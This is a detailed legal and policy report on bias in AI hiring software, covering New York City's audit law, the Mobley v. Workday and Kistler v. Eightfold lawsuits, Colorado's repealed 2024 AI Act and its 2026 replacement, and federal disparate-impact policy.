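There is some direct evidence that employers hide results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. Auditors would benefit from stricter enforcement, which is a reason to treat their accounts with some caution. Half of the published audits contain a low ratio, so many employers do publish unfavorable results.

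The defence and the criticism are compatible. The published audits are good evidence of how auditors work, but because nobody knows what the unpublished ones contain, they cannot show how fair hiring software in New York is or whether the law has reduced discrimination.

Several changes would reduce employers' incentive to avoid disclosure. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool, which would make missing audits easier to detect. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that ranks or scores applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio and discuss a safe harbour, which would protect employers that publish their results from some legal liability. A safe harbour would probably increase disclosure, but applicants rejected by a biased tool might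 lose a legal claim.

Connecticut's new AI law, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, requires notice to applicants but no bias audit. However, a court hearing a discrimination case may consider evidence that the employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers a milder incentive than New York City's mandate to test their tools, keep the results and show them.

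## Mobley v. Workday: suing the company that supplies the screening software

New York City's audit law puts no duties on vendors, but older anti-discrimination statutes may. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a Californian company that is one of the largest vendors of software employers use to collect and screen job applications. He argues that Workday shares legal responsibility for rejecting him. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of his case.

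Applicants can bring a lawsuit like this without a special AI law. Nobody has to test the software in advance, and rejected applicants must prove afterwards what it did, usually from records that someone else holds. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. After nearly four years, the two sides are still disputing whether applicants may sue as a group.

### One applicant and a hundred rejections

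Mobley's account appears in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated in finance from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, in 1995 and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One was a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

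Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. He says the tools learned from biased data and could infer his race from his college and his age from his graduation year. Many employers also required a personality test, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on it. He also alleges in his complaint that Workday's tools drew on pymetrics. Workday has told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI products.

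### Why a software vendor can be an employer's agent

Mobley sued mainly under Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. These statutes bind employers and employment agencies. Workday was not offering the jobs he applied for. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. A month later he added the argument that Workday acted on the employers' behalf, as their agent.

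The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency argued that a vendor can become an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs, as *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains.

Lin accepted the agent argument on July 12, 2024, without mentioning the EEOC. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. One of those courts held an outside firm liable for calculating pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Deciding who gets an interview is at least as central to employment as calculating a pension. Mobley alleged that employers had handed that decision to Workday,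 whose website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Delegation separates Workday from the makers of ordinary office software. Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts people by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet is not an agent, because its product played no part in the decision. She saw no reason to treat screening software differently from a person who screens applicants. Doing so would hold outside recruiters to the law but exempt software written by the same people.

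Workday objected that the words "any agent" only make employers liable for what their agents do. Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor was not liable either, nobody would be liable for it. Applicants could still sue the employers for disparate impact, which requires no intent, but someone rejected by a hundred employers might have to sue each one separately.

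Lin dismissed Mobley's employment agency claim for good, because such agencies find workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his claim that Workday had intended to discriminate by race and age. He had offered no facts that suggested intent, and a company can know that its tool has a bad effect without intending it. That left his disparate impact claims.

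Publicity has made the agent ruling seem more settled than it is. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin decided only that Workday would be an agent if Mobley had described its software correctly. Other judges do not have to follow her. She treated the 1:50 a.m. email as a sign that Workday's algorithm had rejected him, but an employer could have set its own rule to reject anyone who lacked a certain licence. In that case, by her reasoning, Workday would be no more responsible than the company that made the spreadsheet.

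### What the applicants have to prove

A plaintiff in a disparate impact case must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity for a protected group. The defendant has to justify the practice only if the plaintiff does this. Justifying a practice is easier under the ADEA than under Title VII, because a reasonable factor other than age is a sufficient defence. Two federal appeals courts have held that employees can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA but job applicants cannot. Lin disagrees with them, but the question could come up again on appeal.

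To avoid dismissal in 2024, Mobley only had to show that all this was plausible. Lin compared his record of rejections to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified people like him. That comparison was enough for the case to proceed, but it would be weak evidence at trial.

The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people sent more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, while employers made more than 27 million job offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, someone who sent 100 would have about a one in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Mobley's record is therefore unusual, but with so many applicants, some people would match it through bad luck, and others because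 they applied for jobs that few people get. His record also doesn't show how a 28-year-old with the same experience would have fared.

Answering that requires records on many people. Suppose 10,000 applicants over 40 and 10,000 younger ones apply to employers that use an AI feature, and it gives a top grade to 3,000 of the older group and 4,000 of the younger. The impact ratio is 0.75, and chance is not a plausible explanation with numbers this large. An expert would still have to check whether the groups had similar qualifications. To show that the grade mattered, the expert might then compare these applicants with similar people at employers that had switched the feature off. So the plaintiffs need each person's age, grade and application outcome, and they need to know which employers used the feature.

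### From one applicant to a collective

On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). In a collective action, unlike an ordinary class action, people take part only if they sign up. The invitation covered anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and had not recommended hiring them. In addition, either the employer must have received the AI's result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically.

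Workday replied that nobody fits this description, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as not recommended. She left it to the parties to decide whether one rated "good" would too.

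Workday also argued that the applicants were too different from each other, since some were unqualified for some of the jobs and some had received interviews. Lin held that these differences did not matter yet, because the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen even to an applicant who would have lost anyway. Qualifications would matter later, when individuals asked for money. Workday also objected to the size of the group, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that the practice being widespread was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

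The judge stressed that her decision was preliminary. The standard at this stage is hardly stricter than plausibility, and the decision's only effect is that people receive a notice. Once the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to examine the collective more closely and break it up.

The case grew in 2025 and 2026. Workday had bought HiredScore, another maker of screening software, in 2024, and in July 2025 the court told the parties to agree on when Workday would list the customers that had enabled its AI features, according to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026). Workday had objected that HiredScore was "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", HR Dive reported. In March 2026 Lin again let disparate impact claims proceed and let the plaintiffs revise some claims about disability and California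 law, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). The plaintiffs also added a sex discrimination claim that year.

*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, covers Lin's June 22, 2026 ruling on the revised claims. Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs outside it. At a hearing a week before the ruling, Lin called this argument "odd" because it might instead expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of foreign countries, according to Law360 (2026). She ruled that the company could be liable under California law for what it allegedly did at its California headquarters.

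She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. For the same reason, she struck out a theory that Workday was a direct employer, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains. Neither decision settles whether the software disadvantages Asian American applicants.

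### Records in other people's hands

The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data and the results.

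Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The company is entitled to withhold privileged tests, but if it does, outsiders have little reason to give that assurance much weight. The secrecy may also hurt its customers. Strydom advises employers to gather their own evidence of fair screening, since they can't count on being able to use a vendor's tests in their defense.

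Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract gives each employer ownership of that data, so the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. In July 2026 the court decided that storing the records on Workday's servers did not put them in Workday's possession either, because they are in separate password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing, according to Strydom.

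The prospects had looked better a year earlier, when Lin noted that Workday's contracts let it access customers' data if a court orders it to, and that with a customer's consent it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. The plaintiffs can still seek records from the employers, but there are hundreds of them, none is a defendant, and each would have to hand over records that might expose it to a lawsuit.

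### The fight over proof

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so reproduces any biases that shaped that workforce, which Workday denies. The figures of 356 million applications and 27 million offers come from this motion. They indicate how many people the case could affect, but they aren't broken down by group, so they can't show whether any group did worse.

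Workday answered on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings but not the plaintiffs' motion. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) explains that if Lin breaks up the collective, the 15,000 people who joined would have to sue individually. Few of them could afford the experts that such a case requires.

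Workday's most basic argument is that "there is no evidence" its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features, but also from nearly 500 that had not. This is a strong argument against treating a rejection as a sign that AI was involved.

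It is weaker as an argument that most of these people never encountered the AI. If each application had a 112 in 612 chance of going to an employer that had enabled a feature, a person who sent ten would have about an 87% chance of reaching at least one such employer. The real odds could be quite different, because employers vary in size and may not use a feature for every job. Even so, many of the 15,000 probably encountered Workday's AI. The plaintiffs' difficulty is showing which people did and what grades they got.

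Workday says the data it had to hand over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Members of the collective can prove their own ages, but showing a disparity requires comparing them with applicants under 40, who have no reason to join. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years or work history. Such estimates are good enough for deciding who should get a notice and could support rough statistics, but they misclassify people who finished college late and miss those who leave dates off their résumés.

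Workday also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so whether Workday acted as an agent depends on the job. The disputed features are Candidate Skills Match and two HiredScore tools, one that measures how well an application fits a vacancy and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. On Workday's view, a court has no single practice to judge, because two companies built these features with different data, and the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software each choose which to switch on and how to configure them.

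Lin anticipated part of this in 2025. She wrote that in nearly every large disparate impact case, a common policy affects some branches or regions more than others, and may not affect some at all, yet plaintiffs can still prove its overall effect. But they need a common policy to do so, and it is harder to argue that three differently built features are one policy than that a single algorithm is.

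Workday wants a job-by-job analysis, even though pooled results made pymetrics look better. The plaintiffs risk a nationwide average hiding disparities in particular jobs, as pooling did with pymetrics. A smaller class of people who applied to one employer might have a better chance, but it would put far less pressure on Workday to change its products.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the plaintiffs win, they can sue together, but they would still have to prove discrimination.

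### When each company controls one part

The argument over who made the decision is partly a tactic, but it also reflects how employers buy this software. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulations on hiring systems that combine several companies' products. In a typical system, a parser extracts facts from a résumé, a ranking algorithm scores them, and the employer sets a cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that the combination can discriminate even when each part seems unbiased on its own.

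Suppose, for example, that 100 older and 100 younger applicants can all do a job. The younger ones each list five relevant skills on their résumés, and the older ones, who are less used to writing for software, list four. The parser overlooks one skill on 30% of the résumés in each group, so a test of the parser finds no difference by age. The ranking algorithm counts the remaining skills correctly. The employer interviews everyone with a count of at least four, and all 200 applicants listed at least that many.

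All 100 younger applicants pass, because those who lose a skill still have four. But 30 of the older applicants drop to three and are rejected, so the impact ratio is 0.70. A better parser, a lower cut-off, or a ranking method that allows for errors would have prevented this. Each company can therefore argue, with some justification, that another caused the disparity.

Sharma and Molamohammadi add that the company with the legal duty to fix a problem often can't fix it. In the example, the employer can lower the cut-off but can't repair the parser. The parser's maker can reduce errors but probably doesn't know the cut-off, or even that the errors fall harder on older people. When models are updated, vendors may not keep the old versions, and employers may not record their settings. That is a serious problem for a case like Mobley's, which concerns applications going back to 2020.

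They go further and claim that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong. If the companies in the example worked together, they could run the 200 résumés through the complete system and quickly find the ratio of 0.70. But they lack a reason to cooperate when the result might be evidence against them. It would help if companies followed the paper's practical proposals to test the whole system, record which version and cut-off applied to each decision, and agree in their contracts who must fix what. Because the paper is a review and did not test a working system, it doesn't show how often parts that are harmless alone cause harm together.

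Under Title VII, applicants who show that the parts of a selection process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the process as a whole. They then don't have to single out the parser or the cut-off, but the rule doesn't settle which company is liable. Lin's agent ruling makes it possible to hold the vendor responsible as well as the employer. If she later accepts that each employer's settings determined the result, applicants will again have to sue employers, who may understand the software no better than the applicants do.

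### Kistler v. Eightfold: scores as consumer reports

A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, avoids most of these problems because it does not allege bias. Eightfold is another vendor, and its software builds profiles of applicants and scores them. According to Mills, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold does this without adequate disclosure, in breach of consumer-reporting law.

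The main federal law of this kind is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It is best known for credit scores, but it also covers other "consumer reports", including background checks that companies compile for employers. An employer must tell an applicant that it will obtain such a report and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy. The applicant can also ask the reporting company to correct mistakes. If a score from Eightfold is a consumer report, these rights apply to it whatever the applicant's race or age.

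| | *Mobley v. Workday* | A claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Applicants who are Black, female, over 40 or disabled | Anyone who is the subject of a report |
| What is measured? | The software's effect on each group | Disclosure, and the accuracy of the report |
| Over which decisions? | Applications to hundreds of employers over about six years | Each report about one person |
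| Against what threshold? | A significant disparity without sufficient justification | Required notices, and reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy |
| Who is responsible? | Workday, if employers delegated the decision to it | The company that compiled the report, and the employer that used it |
| What follows a failure? | Damages or an order to stop | Damages, in addition to the right to a copy and corrections |

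The evidence is much easier to obtain, because applicants know whether anyone told them about a score or showed it to them. They don't need an expert or data on other people. If a parser dropped a skill from an older applicant's résumé, they could find the mistake and have it corrected without proving that it happened more often to people over 40.

These rights would do less for applicants whose data are accurate but whom the scoring formula treats unfairly, because they could see a low score but have no error to correct. Copies of scores might still help them over time, since Mobley's case lacks, among other things, a record of how the software graded each applicant.

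The theory depends on whether a vendor like Eightfold counts as a company that compiles reports. A vendor could argue that it only supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants, much as Workday says that employers make the decisions. *Kistler* is at an earlier stage than *Mobley*. Mills discussed it as an open case on November 25, 2026, and reported no ruling on whether an applicant's score is a consumer report.

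## Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and its repeal

Derek Mobley could sue Workday only after employers had rejected him, and he then had to find out what the software had done. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have moved much of that work to vendors and employers by requiring them to guard against discrimination in their tools and report any they found to the state. No other state had a general law of this kind, and Colorado's never took effect. The legislature postponed it, the AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law about notices, corrections and human review.

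The 2024 law is Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act. Its replacement is Senate Bill 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) misprints the 2024 law's number as SB 24-204.

### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" from the use of AI that disfavoured people because of a protected characteristic. The list of characteristics was longer than Title VII's and included age, disability, limited English proficiency and veteran status. The definition covered disparate treatment and disparate impact but contained no ratio or significance test. Because it covered only "unlawful" differences, existing law set the threshold, and an employer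 that could justify a disparity under Title VII would presumably not have broken the Colorado act.

The act applied to AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or a home. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the result. This is a much lower threshold than New York City's. A score that counts for a third of the decision can fall outside the city's audit requirement, but Colorado's act would have covered it because it can change the outcome.

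Vendors and deployers each had to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The phrase comes from negligence law, in which courts ask what a sensible person would have done in the same position. A vendor would have struggled to show reasonable care if its own tests showed that its speech recognition made twice as many errors with deaf speakers, and it sold the software for scoring interviews without a warning. A vendor that tested thoroughly but missed a problem that arose only under one customer's unusual settings might have met the duty, even though the problem harmed applicants.

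Companies that followed the act's detailed procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption. A vendor would have had to tell its customers what kinds of data the tool was trained on, in summary form, as well as the tool's known limitations and how it had been tested for discrimination. The vendor would also have had to post a statement on its website about how it managed the risks.

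Employers also needed a written risk programme, judged against a recognised standard such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. They had to complete an impact assessment of each tool every year, and again within 90 days of a major change. The assessment had to state the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. Employers also had to review each tool separately every year to confirm that it was not causing discrimination. Those with fewer than 50 staff could skip most of these requirements if they did not train the tool on their own data and met some other conditions, but they still owed the duty of care.

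An employer that discovered algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Vendors had to notify both the attorney general and their customers. These reports would have given the state information that New York City's agency mostly lacks. But the definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only unlawful discrimination, so an employer that sent a notice would have been admitting that it had broken the law. Many employers would surely have concluded that their disparity was justified and that they had nothing to report. The rule for vendors was stricter because they had to report when their tool was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination.

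Only the attorney general could enforce the act, under a consumer protection law that allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so rejected applicants could not sue under it. The impact assessments that employers submitted to the state were exempt from Colorado's open records law. The public could not have read them, and researchers could not have compared them as they compared New York City's published audits.

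### How the act fell

Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the act with a statement of "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. Five other leading Colorado Democrats voiced similar concerns, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have had to enforce the act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Polis objected to a "complex compliance regime", and industry pushed back for the same reason.

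The objection had some merit, because a company with 60 employees and one résumé screener would have needed a written programme, a yearly assessment, a yearly review and a public statement. But one assessment could have covered several comparable tools, and an assessment done for another law would have counted if it was similar enough. The requirements also had a benefit, since without them an employer can use a screener for years and never check its effect on older or disabled applicants.

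Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025. In a special session that August, they delayed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. The case file in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows how quickly the state stepped back. On April 24 the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. Also on that day the parties jointly asked the court to pause enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. His order bars Weiser from starting even an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has yet to file. It also applies to any law that replaced the act in the same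 legislative session.

Polis signed the replacement 17 days later, on May 14. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that it had broad support from both parties. Legislators had been trying to rewrite the act since it passed and would have had to make a decision before its June start date anyway, so the lawsuit probably sped up the repeal more than it caused it. No judge has ruled on whether the 2024 act was constitutional.

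### The constitutional arguments

xAI's claims fall into four groups, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists as free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. Colorado has not filed an answer, so its side has to come from the text of the act and from earlier cases.

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the speech claim rests on the idea that developing an AI model is a form of expression. xAI argued that the act would force it to replace a search for objective truth with Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The state could answer that the act regulated the use of AI in decisions, and that courts have applied Title VII to written employment tests for half a century without treating the law as censorship. A vendor's duty also covered only the "intended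 and contracted uses" of its system, so it is unclear how much the act would have required of a general chatbot's vendor. xAI had a better argument against the compulsory website statement. Governments may usually require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, but a company might fairly dispute that its risk of discrimination is such a fact.

In its commerce claim, xAI said that Colorado was regulating companies in other states. But the act protected only Colorado residents, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork even though they mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The vagueness claim is also doubtful, because juries routinely apply imprecise terms such as "reasonable care" in negligence cases.

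The equal protection claim was the most serious, and it was the one the federal government joined. The Justice Department (2026) objected both to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to an exemption for tools that promote diversity. It argued that AI outputs will always contain some disparities between groups, so the law would push deployers afraid of liability to discriminate by adjusting their systems until those disparities vanished. In the complaint's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

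Colorado's best reply is again that the definition covered only "unlawful" disparities. It excluded any disparity an employer could justify, so the act did not require equal results. The exemption was also narrower than the department's phrase "discriminatory algorithms" implies. It covered tools used for the "sole purpose" of widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants, not choosing among them, and it gave no protection against Title VII claims. The exemption is still awkward to defend, because it might have covered a tool that showed a job advertisement only to women, if the aim was diversity, but would not have covered one that showed it only to men. The legislature could have deleted the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

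### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the 2024 act's duty of care and most of its requirements to look for discrimination, but keeps the rights the act gave individuals.

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI whose output assists a decision and could change it | Software whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
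| People covered | Colorado residents | Residents, and others considered for an opportunity in Colorado |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by vendors and deployers | No new duty |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required, except for some small deployers | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Vendor's documents | Training data, limitations, tests for discrimination | Training data, limitations and risks, instructions for use and review |
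| Notice before the decision | Sent directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role; details of the tool and data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
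| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for companies that find and fix a violation | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation first |
| Discrimination lawsuits | Left to other laws | Left to other laws, with fault divided between vendor and deployer |

The 2024 act already provided for notice, reasons, correction and an appeal to a person. Some of these rights are weaker under the new law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary describes its consumer rights as "enhanced". The old act required an employer to state its principal reasons for a rejection, while the new one requires it to describe the decision and the part the software played. An employer may also be able to refuse a human review because it would cost too much, which the old act's "technically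 feasible" standard would not have allowed.

Other provisions are stronger. The 2024 act did not define human review. The 2026 act requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". (How often real reviewers depart from a score is an empirical matter that a definition cannot settle.)

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a critical account of the repeal, objects that the new act exempts many industries. The exemptions matter less for employment than this suggests, because the act still covers insurers and health-care organisations when they make decisions about jobs.

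The 2026 act's provision on lawsuits may be its most useful addition for rejected applicants. It confirms that both vendors and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when software materially influences a decision. Workday, a vendor, is still disputing vendor liability in federal court. A Colorado court must divide fault between the vendor and the deployer, and the vendor is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to.

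If an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the vendor 30%, the employer owes $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the applicant may be unable to collect the vendor's share, because the act creates no new right to collect the whole sum from one company. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so the vendor cannot use its standard contract to shift its $30,000 to the employer. Dividing fault will be hard when each part of a system looks harmless on its own, as in the example of the résumé parser and the cut-off.

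### One applicant under both laws

Suppose Ana, who is 58 and lives in Denver, applies for an accounting job at a company with 300 employees. Software scores each résumé out of 100, and the company normally interviews people who score at least 60. The software fails to read the entry for a job Ana held for ten years. It gives her 48, and the company rejects her.

If the 2024 act had taken effect, the company would have told her about the software before using it. When it rejected her, it would have explained the principal reasons, how the software contributed to the decision, and what types of data the software had used and where they came from. She could have noticed that ten years were missing, corrected the record and appealed to a person. By then the company should also have completed an impact assessment that considered age.

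Under the 2026 act, she may see only a link to a general notice when she applies. Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must describe the decision, explain what part the software played and tell her how to ask for more information. If she asks, she can find out the name of the tool and the categories of data it used, correct the missing entry and request a human review. A reviewer who looks at her résumé will see the ten years and may well put her through. But the act does not require the company to hold the job open, so it may already be filled.

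Suppose the software read her résumé correctly but gave her 48 because its model lowers scores for long careers. It passes 40 of every 100 applicants over age 40 and 60 of every 100 younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. Ana has no error to correct, and the 2026 act does not entitle her to have the score corrected. The reviewer might disagree with her score, but one file does not show that older applicants are doing worse. Nobody at the company has to calculate the ratio. The 2024 act would have required somebody to consider whether the tool disadvantaged older people and, if it did so unlawfully, to report it.

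She could still bring an age discrimination case under older state or federal law. The 2026 act helps a little, because companies must keep records of their compliance for three years, and these may include which version of the software they used. But the records don't have to include other applicants' ages or scores, which she would need to prove a disparity.

### Whether the law will apply from January 2027

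As of November 20, 2026, the start date was still January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by the start date. Draft rules published in August also proposed standards for when software "materially influences" a decision, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) explained.

Business groups wanted more time. The US Chamber of Commerce's letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Department of Law had kept the January date in its October draft and offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

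The April court order is a bigger obstacle, because it also covers the replacement law. It gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction after the final adoption of rules implementing the 2024 act or its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated a June 11 deadline by counting from the signing of the new law, but the order's reference to rulemaking fits better with counting from the adoption of final rules. As of mid-November, the court file showed no motion for an injunction.

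Unless the court changes its order, the law can take effect on January 1 while the attorney general remains unable to investigate anyone under it. Even after the pause ended, he could not pursue violations that occurred during it. If Ana's employer ignored her request for a review in January, she could not sue under the act, and the attorney general, the only official who can enforce it, could not act for her. xAI's claims may still disappear, since EPIC points out that the repeal removed many of the provisions xAI had attacked. The legislature has budgeted only $46,190 and four tenths of one employee for the first year of enforcement.

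### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's law was part of a wider campaign against disparate impact liability. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as the law allows. The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, required a review of pending ones, and asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law or the Constitution overrides state rules that impose this liability. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers whose charges it closes can still sue their employers.

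In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, also issued an opinion against the 1978 Guidelines. The opinion guides federal agencies, but judges do not have to follow it.

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, New Jersey's attorney general and civil rights division adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools, among other subjects. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included a lending model's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants. According to EPIC, 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed a plan in Congress, supported by Polis, to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

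### Quotas or barriers

Critics of disparate impact say that it leads employers to hire by quota. An employer with a gap in its selection rates can defend its test, but the defence is expensive and a court might reject it. Suppose a validation study would cost $200,000, and quietly adjusting the results until the ratio of selection rates reaches 0.81 would cost almost nothing. A cautious employer will adjust the results. Some applicants then lose jobs because of their race or sex, which Title VII was meant to prevent.

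The Supreme Court took this worry seriously in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than others and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, since it had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. Justice Scalia added that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection, which it has not yet done.

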